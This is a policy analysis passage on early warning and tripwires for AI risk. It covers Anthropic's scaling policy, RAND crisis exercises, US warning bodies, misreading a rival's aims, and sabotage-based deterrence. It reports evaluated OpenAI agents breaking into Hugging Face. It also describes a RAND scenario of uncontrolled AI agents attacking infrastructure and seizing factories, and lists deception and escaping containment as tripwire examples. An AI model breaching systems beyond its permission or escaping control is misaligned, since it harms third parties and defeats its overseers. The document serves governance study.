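People who favour fixed triggers, or tripwires, want to prevent delay and excuses. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) proposes commitments of the form "if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place", even if the developer has to delay the model. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure users could not get that help and terrorists could not steal the model.

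People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can accept the same commitment, because those who think it is far off expect the commitment to require little of them for now. It also gives testers a specific capability to test for and gives engineers a deadline. The "if" can include a buffer, so that the protections start when tests show a model approaching the capability. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed six capabilities that might warrant such commitments.

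Sarma and colleagues also want concrete triggers, but only for reassessing plans. They advise against automatic responses because thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people will dispute their significance when they are crossed, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They point out that AI has already passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks meant to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

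*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* draws the opposite lesson from similar history. It lists triggers that someone might have written in 2020, such as AI that appears to deceive people or that breaks out of containment in a toy experiment. It argues that models have now done, or nearly done, all these things and that companies should pause. The list is weak evidence of what people would have agreed to in 2020, because its author already knew what had happened.

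Neither set of examples really tests tripwires, since no government had promised to act when AI reached those points. Supporters of tripwires could fairly reply that the examples show what happens without such a promise, and could also cite the ten-month delay in correcting the first American chip controls.

Anthropic is a better test because it wrote down its triggers. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 tied stricter safeguards to specified capabilities. Anthropic (2026) says in *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* that the policy led it to build better filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, and that it activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025. Other companies adopted similar policies.

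But Anthropic found the preset levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models were available. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing one of the levels would persuade governments to act, but this mostly did not happen.

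In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company argued pausing alone would let less careful competitors take the lead. Another argument was that triggers with burdensome consequences gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed them. Karnofsky, who had promoted if-then commitments, led the revision and wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he took significant responsibility for the change.

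Williams and Freund conclude that it is better for Anthropic to be honest about constraints than to maintain a promise it would not keep. They note that the old policy already had an escape clause. But in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi reports that many outsiders thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some now consider such promises worthless.

Anthropic's trigger worked when the company could afford the response and carry it out alone, but failed when the response was very expensive or depended on competitors and governments. This suggests making cheap, reversible responses automatic and leaving expensive ones to the minister. If the evidence is ambiguous, the ministry would treat the trigger for a cheap response as crossed unless its testers could rule that out. The minister would have to approve an expensive response by a set deadline or give written reasons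 for refusing.

The ministry also ensures that the official who declares that an indicator has reached its level does not control the budget for the response. Planners can change a level only at a quarterly review, and never while an indicator is close to it. Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, less than five months after version 3.0. A trigger does little to prevent delay if its owner can rewrite it at any time, though frequent revision may be sensible when the technology is changing quickly.

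### A sample trigger sheet

The ministry puts its triggers on one page. The levels are invented, and the first and fourth come from the cost calculations above.

| Indicator | Level | Owner | Deadline | First action | Stand down when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast that catching up with the frontier is easy | 50% | Head of forecasting | Minister decides in 30 days | Sign the network-defence contracts | Below 35% for three months; order nothing further |
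| Time a Chinese model takes to match the newest American one on Epoch AI's index | Four months or less | Head of model testing | 7 days | Run private tests and update the forecast | Private tests put the gap above four months |
| Compute that a strong Chinese model needed | A tenth of the usual, on two independent estimates | Head of chip analysis | 14 days | Ask allies and AI companies at home to check | A revised estimate is above a fifth |
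| Chance that AI able to shut down a defended military network first appears 11 to 17 months from now | 10% | Head of forecasting | Minister decides in 30 days | Start the 18-month software programme | Below 5% at two quarterly reviews |
| An ally's export licences for chipmaking tools | Up a fifth in a year | Head of trade analysis | 14 days | Raise it privately with the ally | Back to the old level for two quarters |

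The fourth row starts at 11 months instead of 10 because the minister may take a month to decide. In the rows based on forecasts, the level for standing down is well below the trigger, so a forecast moving between 49 and 51 percent does not make the ministry start and stop the same programme every few weeks.

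## Getting warnings to decision-makers and rehearsing the response

The ministry's trigger sheet lists who watches each indicator and when the minister must decide. It achieves nothing if a warning gets stuck in an inbox or arrives when the minister is busy. Planners therefore have to design the route a warning takes and test it before they need it.

### Why correct warnings go unused

Some warnings come too early. In September 1999, a US commission led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman predicted that Americans would probably die in attacks on American soil, possibly in large numbers, during the next 25 years. The September 11 attacks came within two years. But the commission had given no specific date and named no attacker, so an official who read its warning had no particular reason to act that month.

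Other warnings go unanswered because no one is responsible for answering them, even when they are addressed to specific people. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote to headquarters about suspicious people attending flight schools in Arizona. The agent addressed the memo to specific managers, but they did not see it until after the attacks of 11 September.

A warning can also be lost before it reaches decision-makers. The night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, engineers at a contractor warned that cold weather could weaken the rubber seals in its boosters. Their own managers overruled them, and the NASA officials who made the final launch decision never heard about the objections. Each additional person who must pass a warning on adds to this risk. If each person has an 80 percent chance of forwarding it, a warning gets through two people 64 percent of the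 time and four people only 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴).

Leaders who receive a warning may not believe it if acting on it would be expensive. In 2008 the owner of the Fukushima nuclear plant calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres there, far higher than the plant's defences. Managers asked for more research instead of building a higher wall, and a tsunami nearly that high flooded the plant in 2011.

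Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from 2021 to 2025, argues in *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026) that institutions discount evidence because acting before a danger is certain seems costly or alarmist. Her examples are the Phoenix memo and the Challenger and Fukushima disasters. They can be criticized for relying on hindsight, but they are good evidence of where warnings get lost, because investigators could establish who had read what.

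A busy leader can neglect a warning without disagreeing with it. If a minister sets aside an hour a week for warnings and 12 teams each want 20 minutes, nine of them have to wait. A warning about a capability gap that shrinks by a few days each week will rarely seem the most urgent.

The people who need to raise the alarm about AI may not know there is anything to report. In July 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating a group of its agents, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents took more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained them, and Easterly writes that OpenAI did not realise for several days that its agents were responsible. CNAS (2026) warns that the incidents policymakers and the public see may be only "the tip of the iceberg".

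### Someone who has to answer

The ministry adds a column to its trigger sheet naming the recipient of each warning. The recipient must reply in writing by the deadline and either act, refuse with reasons, or ask for specific further evidence. If there is no reply, the indicator's owner goes straight to the minister. Every recipient also has a deputy, since an indicator may well reach its trigger level while the recipient is on holiday.

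Regular contact with researchers, which American officials had too little of before R1, helps officials understand the warnings they receive. A 2026 presidential memo directs agencies including the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to keep up "deep, proactive" partnerships with the AI industry, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. Companies know the most about their own models, but they also want contracts and light regulation. The ministry therefore includes people from universities and open-source projects, who make up half of the same dozen people it calls each month. It asks the group for probabilities on a few standing questions so that planners can see when someone changes their mind and can score the answers later.

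An appointed dissenter is harder to use well. Israel's military intelligence created a devil's advocate unit after the surprise of 1973, and still had one when Hamas attacked in October 2023. This one case shows that a government can have a dissenter and still be surprised, though not that dissenters are useless. Part of the difficulty is that objections made whatever the evidence carry no information (their likelihood ratio is 1), and colleagues learn to ignore them. The ministry asks its dissenter for a probability instead of an objection, and for the observation that would change it. The dissenter has to do this only when the minister is about to refuse or stand down a response, and a new person takes the job every six months.

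Inquiries into failed warnings often examine analysts and commanders but not political leaders. The Agranat Commission, which investigated why Israel was surprised in 1973, recommended dismissing General Elazar and the head of military intelligence, but did not judge the responsibility of ministers. Prime Minister Golda Meir resigned anyway within two weeks. An American commission that reported in 2005 on the false estimates of Iraqi weapons had no authority to examine how policymakers had used those estimates.

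Ikani's separate scores for analysis, transmission and political reception are a better model. The ministry reviews when each person received the warning, what disadvantages they saw in acting on it, and what they did instead. To guard against hindsight bias, it also reviews a random sample of warnings about events that did not happen.

### RAND's Day After exercises

A ministry can test much of this by rehearsing a crisis. RAND has long done so with a method called "The Day After". Its *Strategic Information Warfare* describes how the method was used for nuclear proliferation and then for attacks on information systems. RAND now runs a series about AGI, and Rich Girven of RAND says the aim is "not prediction but preparedness". He counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year.

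Each exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to sixteen people play members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The players discuss options from their fictional staffs and recommend a course of action to the president. In a second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the players review their original advice. Notetakers record what the players argued about and which capabilities and plans they wished they had.

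#### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario about a race to AGI. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold that it considers AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

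Players often recommended more capital for American laboratories and looser energy regulation. They also looked for ways to give the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed about what to do with America's lead. Those most worried about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's, while those most worried about AI's danger to humanity were willing to trade some of the lead for an understanding with Beijing.

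Much of the argument was about facts that nobody in the room could check, such as whether China's 12-month timetable was realistic and whether the American company was right about its own model. The players also wanted to know whether the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage. Those who thought it would were more willing to risk destabilising relations with China and to bypass the government's normal procedures to act quickly. Players' estimates of how much time they had depended partly on how they each defined AGI. A government could settle some of these disagreements before a crisis by agreeing on a definition and a set of tests.

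A hypothetical example shows how much testing could help. Suppose that, before the company makes its claim, the players think there is a 10 percent chance it has AGI. They think there is an 80 percent chance it would make the claim and ask for money if it had AGI, and a 20 percent chance if it did not, perhaps because it was short of cash. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the claim raises the forecast to 31 percent. Government testers then run private tests that an AGI would pass 90 percent of the time and a lesser model 10 percent of the time. A pass raises the forecast to 80 percent, and a failure lowers it to about 5 percent. Those results would justify very different advice to the president, but the testers can deliver them in time only if they already have the tests, the staff and access to the model.

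#### Robot Insurgency

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which the players do not at first know who their enemy is. A cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible. The agents have spread around the world, have begun to take over factories, and do not communicate.

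RAND ran this scenario four times, beginning in spring 2025. In every run, the players' first-turn advice depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | What they would want from China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Nothing; China is the target |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Membership |
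| Uncontrolled AI agents | Lock down networks worldwide | Rapid, close cooperation |

The players thought these responses ruled each other out, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. They all wanted a faster way to identify an attacker. Some steps made sense whoever was responsible, such as better defending critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots.

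The groups also found that they did not know how to carry out their own advice. Every group wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do it. They had no list of the most vulnerable infrastructure, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. In the second turn every group wanted to attack the agents. The groups' ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks it would need to coordinate any of this. All four wanted a back channel to Beijing that had been set up before the crisis.

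Members of the two groups that discussed the public disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Some saw it as civil defence, while others feared people would wreck equipment needed for recovery.

The scenario goes much further than anything that has happened, but it is already hard to tell who, if anyone, ordered an attack. Nguyen recounts in *Scaling Intelligence* that in November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude model to do 80 to 90 percent of the work. An investigator who traced the attack only as far as the model would have found an American product. In the Hugging Face incident, nobody had ordered the attack.

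### What such games cannot prove

The players were not representative of real decision-makers. Of the 50 people in Smith and colleagues' four groups, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In one run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. RAND also invited people partly because they were interested in AI, so real cabinet members might be slower to take the problem seriously.

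Even with ideal players, four runs give little evidence of how common a reaction is. If only 47 percent of groups would ask for a back channel to China, there would still be about a 5 percent chance that all four did (0.47⁴). RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs.

A bigger problem is that the script shapes the findings. RAND didn't tell the players in Robot Insurgency who had attacked them, so they naturally wanted better attribution. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that players in ten runs of a scenario about an AI-designed virus put biological surveillance and early warning at the top of their list. These are sensible requests, but they don't show which investment a government should make first. Players in a two-hour game can also ask for everything, because they don't have to fund any of it.

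The games also cannot show that the capabilities would help. RAND plans to let some later groups attribute the attack quickly, which is a better test. It could improve the test further by choosing those groups at random and having outside judges rate each group's decisions without knowing which groups had the ability.

One run of a game is enough, however, to show that a plan won't work. If the players cannot say who has the authority to disconnect a data centre, the government has learned something useful whether or not the players are typical. Finding such problems is the best reason for a ministry to run these games.

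The invented ministry therefore rehearses its own trigger sheet. The head of forecasting announces that the forecast has reached 50 percent, and the officials who would do the job in a real event try to get the network-defence contracts ready for signature. They discover that the finance ministry takes 45 days to approve spending on this scale, so the minister cannot sign within 30. The planners ask for advance approval that takes effect only if the trigger is met. In the next rehearsal, they remove the minister and the head of forecasting. They give the players an ambiguous result from one test and an hour to decide what to tell allies.

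### Who does this work at the end of 2026

The United States has several bodies that could receive a warning about AI, most of them new, but in 2025 it moved to close two older offices that looked further ahead. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the closure of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which had studied the long-term military balance since 1973, and called for a plan to rebuild it around the department's priorities. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced the closure of the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote *Global Trends*, a public study issued every four years that looked about two decades ahead. Gabbard's office accused the group of promoting a political agenda in a draft of the next edition.

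Whether or not that accusation is fair, closing such an office may mean losing the people who remember which past assumptions failed, even if another office replaces it.

| American body | Main task | Timetable | Weakness as a warning system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Steering Committee, Pentagon | Anticipate advanced AI, assess rivals and plan the military's response | Meets at least quarterly; report due 31 January 2027; mandate ends 31 December 2027 | Slow meetings and no required triggers |
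| Super Intelligence Force, White House | Coordinate federal work on AI | 120 days from mid-October 2026 | Short mandate and voluntary commitments from companies |
| CAISI, Commerce Department | Test American and foreign models | Continuous | Measures risks but does not decide what to do about them |

Congress created the Pentagon committee through the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defence law. It gives the committee six tasks:

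- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including AGI
- analyse where models and the technologies behind them are heading over several time horizons
- assess how adversaries may use AI, including any attempt to build AGI
- study how advanced AI in military networks would affect future commanders
- develop a strategy for adopting it, with human override, resource needs and measurable goals
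- analyse the threat from adversaries' AI and develop options for defence

The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, whose members include the deputy heads of the armed services and the Pentagon's chief financial officer. Unlike most groups of forecasters, they can move money and troops. But a new model can become ordinary between two quarterly meetings, and the law does not require the committee to say what evidence would make it act. The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of the January report, so readers can check that part for dated forecasts or triggers.

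The White House task force is closer to the president. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and it reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Other members come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and asked the president's science advisers for a study of AI risk covering cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. The 120 days end in mid-February 2027 if counted from 15 October.

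On 3 December the task force agreed on deadlines with six companies that had signed a voluntary accord in September. Faisal (2026) writes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that by the end of the year each company must set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January the companies must have minimum standards for their internal controls, and a committee of each board must review compliance. There is no deadline for finishing an audit and no clear penalty for missing a date. Contact between the companies and the task force will go through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This is convenient for routine business, but urgent warnings should be able to go directly.

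CAISI, whose estimates of the capability gap appear earlier, is the closest thing the United States has to a public source of indicators. Its mandate includes assessing foreign models and the state of international AI competition. CNAS wants Congress and the administration to expand CAISI's capacity and require more information from companies.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* provides for a voluntary clearinghouse in which the government, AI companies and infrastructure operators find software flaws and distribute the fixes, which connects warnings directly to a response. But Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, told Axios (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026) that CISA lacks "the bench strength" to keep policymakers informed about how threats are changing.

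Britain's AI Security Institute tests today's models, while a Ministry of Defence centre publishes *Global Strategic Trends*, whose 2024 edition looks ahead to 2055. The years in which a minister could still change a plan fall between these two horizons. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses threats for the prime minister, would be a natural place to combine their findings.

The European Union has a legal route for some warnings about AI. Under its AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can send a "qualified alert" to the European Commission's AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission can then investigate. Most American warnings about AI lack a named recipient with the power to act on them. But the Act does not cover military or national security uses, so member states need another route for warnings about a rival's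 army.

Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that China should build systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. Two months earlier, Chinese universities and research institutes had formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents them in dealings with foreign safety institutes. Outsiders know much less about how a warning would get from a Chinese laboratory to the leadership. An American official with an urgent message about an AI accident might not know whom to call, a problem the players in Robot Insurgency ran into.

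### A weekly AI risk council

Easterly's article, published on 25 August 2026, proposes a council of technical leaders from American AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials, which would meet every week to examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of Chinese models. Members would then ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation of the evidence is, and what the government should do now if it is true. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment with the evidence for and against each scenario, the main gaps in knowledge, and steps to reduce the risk. The assessment would go to one senior White House official with the authority to order tests, start an emergency response or alert the president.

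The proposal addresses several of the failures described above. It makes clear who is responsible for a warning, lets the warning reach top decision-makers quickly, and uses the weekly meeting to review slow changes regularly. It would also need no new agency or law. Easterly's evidence that rivals will cooperate is the Joint Cyber Defence Collaborative, which brought technology companies and officials together at CISA. She led CISA at the time, so she is not a neutral judge of how well the collaborative worked, though she calls it "imperfect".

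The question about the most dangerous plausible story is the weakest part. Council members can always find a story to answer it, and the experts Tetlock studied raised their probabilities for almost any future they worked through in detail. If each week's story had a 2 percent chance of being true, the official would get about one correct warning a year and 51 false ones, and might stop reading before the correct one arrived. The council can reduce this problem by having members give probabilities before they discuss the stories, and by attaching those probabilities to the assessment. At 2 percent, the cost-loss rule would justify a test that costs less than a fiftieth of the loss it could prevent, but would rarely justify an emergency response.

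The companies would also have conflicts of interest, because they would be judging the danger of Chinese and open-weight models that compete with their own, and reporting their own near misses in front of American competitors. Unless a law required full disclosure, they could leave out whatever was most embarrassing. Academic researchers and CAISI's testers should therefore sit on the council too, and companies should be able to report incidents to the government privately before the meeting.

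With those changes, the council would be worth trying, perhaps for six months. The task force that already reports to the president could take on this job when its 120 days run out. The trial should include a record of what the council warned of, what the responsible official did in response, and how long each decision took.

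## How a rival reads and reacts to warning

Unlike a storm, which forecasts don't affect, a rival government may change its plans because it has noticed a warning or what people did about it. Chinese officials can read Washington's announcements, and their intelligence services may well learn what is on the ministry's trigger sheet. Planners therefore have to consider how their precautions look to Beijing.

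### Warnings that help cause what they warn of

Suppose neither China nor the ministry's country is racing, meaning trying to build AGI before anyone else, even at the expense of other goals. The ministry's planners and their Chinese counterparts each think there is a 30 percent chance that the other country is racing.

The ministry signs its network-defence contracts. Chinese planners think a racing country would be twice as likely to do this as one that was not racing, because it would want protection before it alarmed its rivals. They raise their estimate that the ministry's country is racing from 30 to 46 percent, and Beijing gives its laboratories more money and chips. The ministry had judged this extra support 60 percent likely if China was racing and 20 percent likely if it was not, so it raises its own estimate that China is racing from 30 to 56 percent. It now has grounds for another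 precaution, which will alarm Beijing again.

The mistake is in the 20 percent figure, which was fair for a China that had seen nothing alarming. A China that had just watched the ministry sign might respond with a push half the time even if it was not racing. The likelihood ratio then falls from 3 to 1.2, and the forecast rises only to 34 percent. The planners now keep a dated list of every action by their own side that Beijing could see, and check it before they treat a Chinese move as evidence.

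Political scientists call this problem the security dilemma. Steps that make one state safer make others feel less safe, even if nobody wants a fight. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when outsiders cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI makes them hard to tell apart, since a model that finds software flaws for a defender to fix can also find them for an attacker. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can easily disagree about who is ahead.

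Restraint may calm a frightened rival, but it gives an ambitious one more time. The ministry therefore needs some idea of what China wants, and the Cold War shows how badly a government can misjudge a rival's programme.

### The missile gap, 1957–1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it used the same kind of rocket to launch the satellite Sputnik. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American politicians and journalists began to warn of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and official estimates supported them.

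| Date of American estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | 100 possible in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 now |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 now |
| Actual number, September 1961 | About 4 |

The R-7 was huge and slow to fuel, so Soviet leaders built only a few launch pads for it and waited for a better missile. By the autumn of 1961, the United States had several dozen intercontinental missiles.

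American analysts had few photographs of the places where Soviet missiles might be. They worked out what Soviet factories could produce and assumed that Soviet leaders would want much of it. In June 1961 the Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, still gave the highest estimate. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, correctly thought there were only a few Soviet launchers, though this estimate also served their interests. Photographs from reconnaissance satellites largely settled the matter that summer.

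By then the warning had affected policy. President Eisenhower had sped up American missile programmes and arranged to base shorter-range missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, but a month later the administration asked for more missile submarines and more capacity to build Minuteman missiles. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen and 41 missile submarines.

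In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, a Pentagon official, announced that the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear strength. Khrushchev could no longer bluff about his missiles, and he had too few to match the American force. The next spring he decided to put shorter-range missiles in Cuba. Many historians think he was partly trying to make up for this weakness, though he also wanted to protect the Cuban government. The Soviet Union then built intercontinental missiles quickly and had more than the United States by about 1970.

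McNamara conceded in 1967 that the United States had built more than it needed because it had planned against what the Soviet Union might build, and that the Soviet Union had reacted. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter objected that American estimates of Soviet forces in the 1960s had repeatedly been too low, when exaggerated fears should have made them too high. His point applies mainly to the years after the missile gap. It is also a reason not to overcorrect, since a government embarrassed by one false alarm can underrate the real build-up that follows.

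Analysts can also confuse what China could do in AI with what it will do. The ministry now records "could train", "plans to train" and "has trained" in separate columns.

### Is China racing for AGI?

Some Chinese evidence points to a race. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. American analysts usually translate this as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", a much more modest aim. Company leaders have been clearer. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has said his company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. But both men speak for companies that need to attract talent or investment, and neither sets state policy.

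China's official AI targets are mostly about adoption. The cabinet's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for more than 70 percent uptake of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications.

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet seem to be racing, at least in public. They see little of the secrecy and technology control that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Public silence is weak evidence that China is not racing, because a secret programme would also be quiet. Beijing's refusal to let an American buyer acquire Manus was a form of technology control. But Chinese laboratories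 give away many of their strongest models, which a state hoping to monopolise AGI would probably try to stop.

Chip orders are another clue. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they could legally buy, as China tried to build its own supply. Liang has called chips his company's main constraint, so a country trying to reach AGI in the next year or two would have strong reasons to buy them. The low orders are therefore evidence against an immediate dash, but we can infer little from them about a race planned for the 2030s, for which independence from American suppliers would be useful. Bessent was also defending his government's chip policy at the time.

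On balance, it looks like the Chinese state mainly wants AI adoption, while several Chinese companies are aiming for AGI. This fits CNAS's finding that China's approach is messy. The approach could change quickly, because the state can redirect the companies' chips.

#### One data-centre programme, two readings

In February 2022 the Chinese government finished approving eight national computing hubs under a programme called "Eastern Data, Western Computing", which moves data processing from the crowded coast to inland provinces with cheaper land and electricity. Almost everything about such a programme fits both views of China's aims.

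| What an observer might see | If China is racing for AGI | If China puts adoption first |
|---|---|---|
| Very large sites in remote provinces | Room and power for a huge training run | Cheap computing for hospitals, factories and offices |
| Chinese chips instead of Nvidia's | Protection from an embargo during the final push | Guaranteed orders for the domestic chip industry |
| Subsidised electricity | The state is paying for frontier research | Local officials are competing for investment |
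| Half-empty buildings | The state is reserving space for a secret project | Local officials built too much |

The programme began before ChatGPT, so its planners were probably not thinking about a race for AGI, but a hub built to serve hospitals can later be used to train a frontier model.

Suppose the ministry thinks the hubs would keep growing with probability 0.95 if China is racing and 0.90 if it is not. Seeing them grow would raise a 30 percent forecast that China is racing only to 31 percent. The ministry might give probabilities of 0.40 and 0.10 to a single customer taking over most of a hub's AI chips for three months, and seeing that would raise the forecast from 30 to 63 percent. The ministry should therefore spend less effort counting buildings and more finding out who rents the chips.

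A Chinese analyst looking at American data centres has the same problem, but with more alarming statements to interpret. Rendall and colleagues cite a congressional commission's 2024 call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also point out that Washington had repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which a government set on racing would not do. That evidence weakened in mid-November, the month after their paper appeared, when the Commerce Department tightened the controls and restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres.

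### Deterring a dash by threatening sabotage

Even if neither side can be sure of the other's aims, each might deter the other from trying to reach superintelligence first. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose that states do this by threatening sabotage. The three fear that officials in a race would accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" of AI rather than fall behind.

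They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival racing for AI dominance would disable the project. It could start by spying and covertly interfering with training, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. Fear of this response would deter both sides from trying. Hendrycks and his co-authors think great powers are already roughly in this position, because AI projects are so easy to spy on and damage. To keep it stable, they recommend making the steps of escalation clear to rivals, building data centres away from cities, and giving each side a better view of the other's projects.

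The threat works only if each side can tell a dash from ordinary research. Suppose a rival has a 5 percent chance of making a dash in any year, and intelligence services detect 70 percent of real dashes but raise a false alarm in 10 percent of other years. They would sound the alarm in about 13 years out of 100, and the rival would be making a dash in only three or four of them. A state that responded to every alarm with sabotage would attack an innocent rival nearly three times out of four. If the services caught 90 percent of dashes and raised false alarms in only 1 percent of other years, 83 percent of alarms would be real. The record on hidden projects contains no evidence that any intelligence service is that accurate today.

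Critics have raised several other objections:

- **No obvious red line.** Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), contrast a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, with AI progress, which has no agreed point at which a rival must act.
- **Too little time.** David Abecassis of MIRI argues that the last stage before superintelligence could be so fast that states would have to draw their red lines much earlier.
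- **Doubtful results.** Rendall and colleagues question whether cyberattacks would stop a project, and find it hard to imagine either country bombing a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless.
- **Doubtful need.** The political scientist James Fearon, one of the contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI, because decoys, dispersal and disconnected systems would still make a disarming first strike too risky. If he is right, a rival's lead in AI would be less threatening, and a threat to start a war over it would be harder to believe.

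Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). On red lines, they argue that deterrence has always had grey areas, which rivals can narrow by talking. A natural red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research without people. On visibility and results, the original paper points out that laboratories' security is poor and that frontier projects need large, exposed data centres, which would take years to bury. Hendrycks and Khoja also consider the alternatives to MAIM, such as an unrestrained race, to be worse.

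The reply about red lines is reasonable for a fully automated laboratory but less so for one still approaching full automation. AI already does a growing share of research at leading companies, so a rival would have to judge from outside whether that share was 80 or 100 percent. The point about poor security could also stop being true if companies took the threat of sabotage seriously.

Better visibility can also make an attack more likely. Rendall and colleagues think states would be most willing to risk war if they could see that a rival's AI was already improving itself rapidly. Visibility helps if it discourages the rival from starting, but it may be dangerous after that. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, adds that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, even if the belief is false. In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, some players wanted to hinder China's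 programme although nobody in the room could check its timetable.

MAIM is more convincing as a description of a danger than as a plan for stability. Leaders might well sabotage a rival's AI project, and better monitoring would make them less likely to do so by mistake.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

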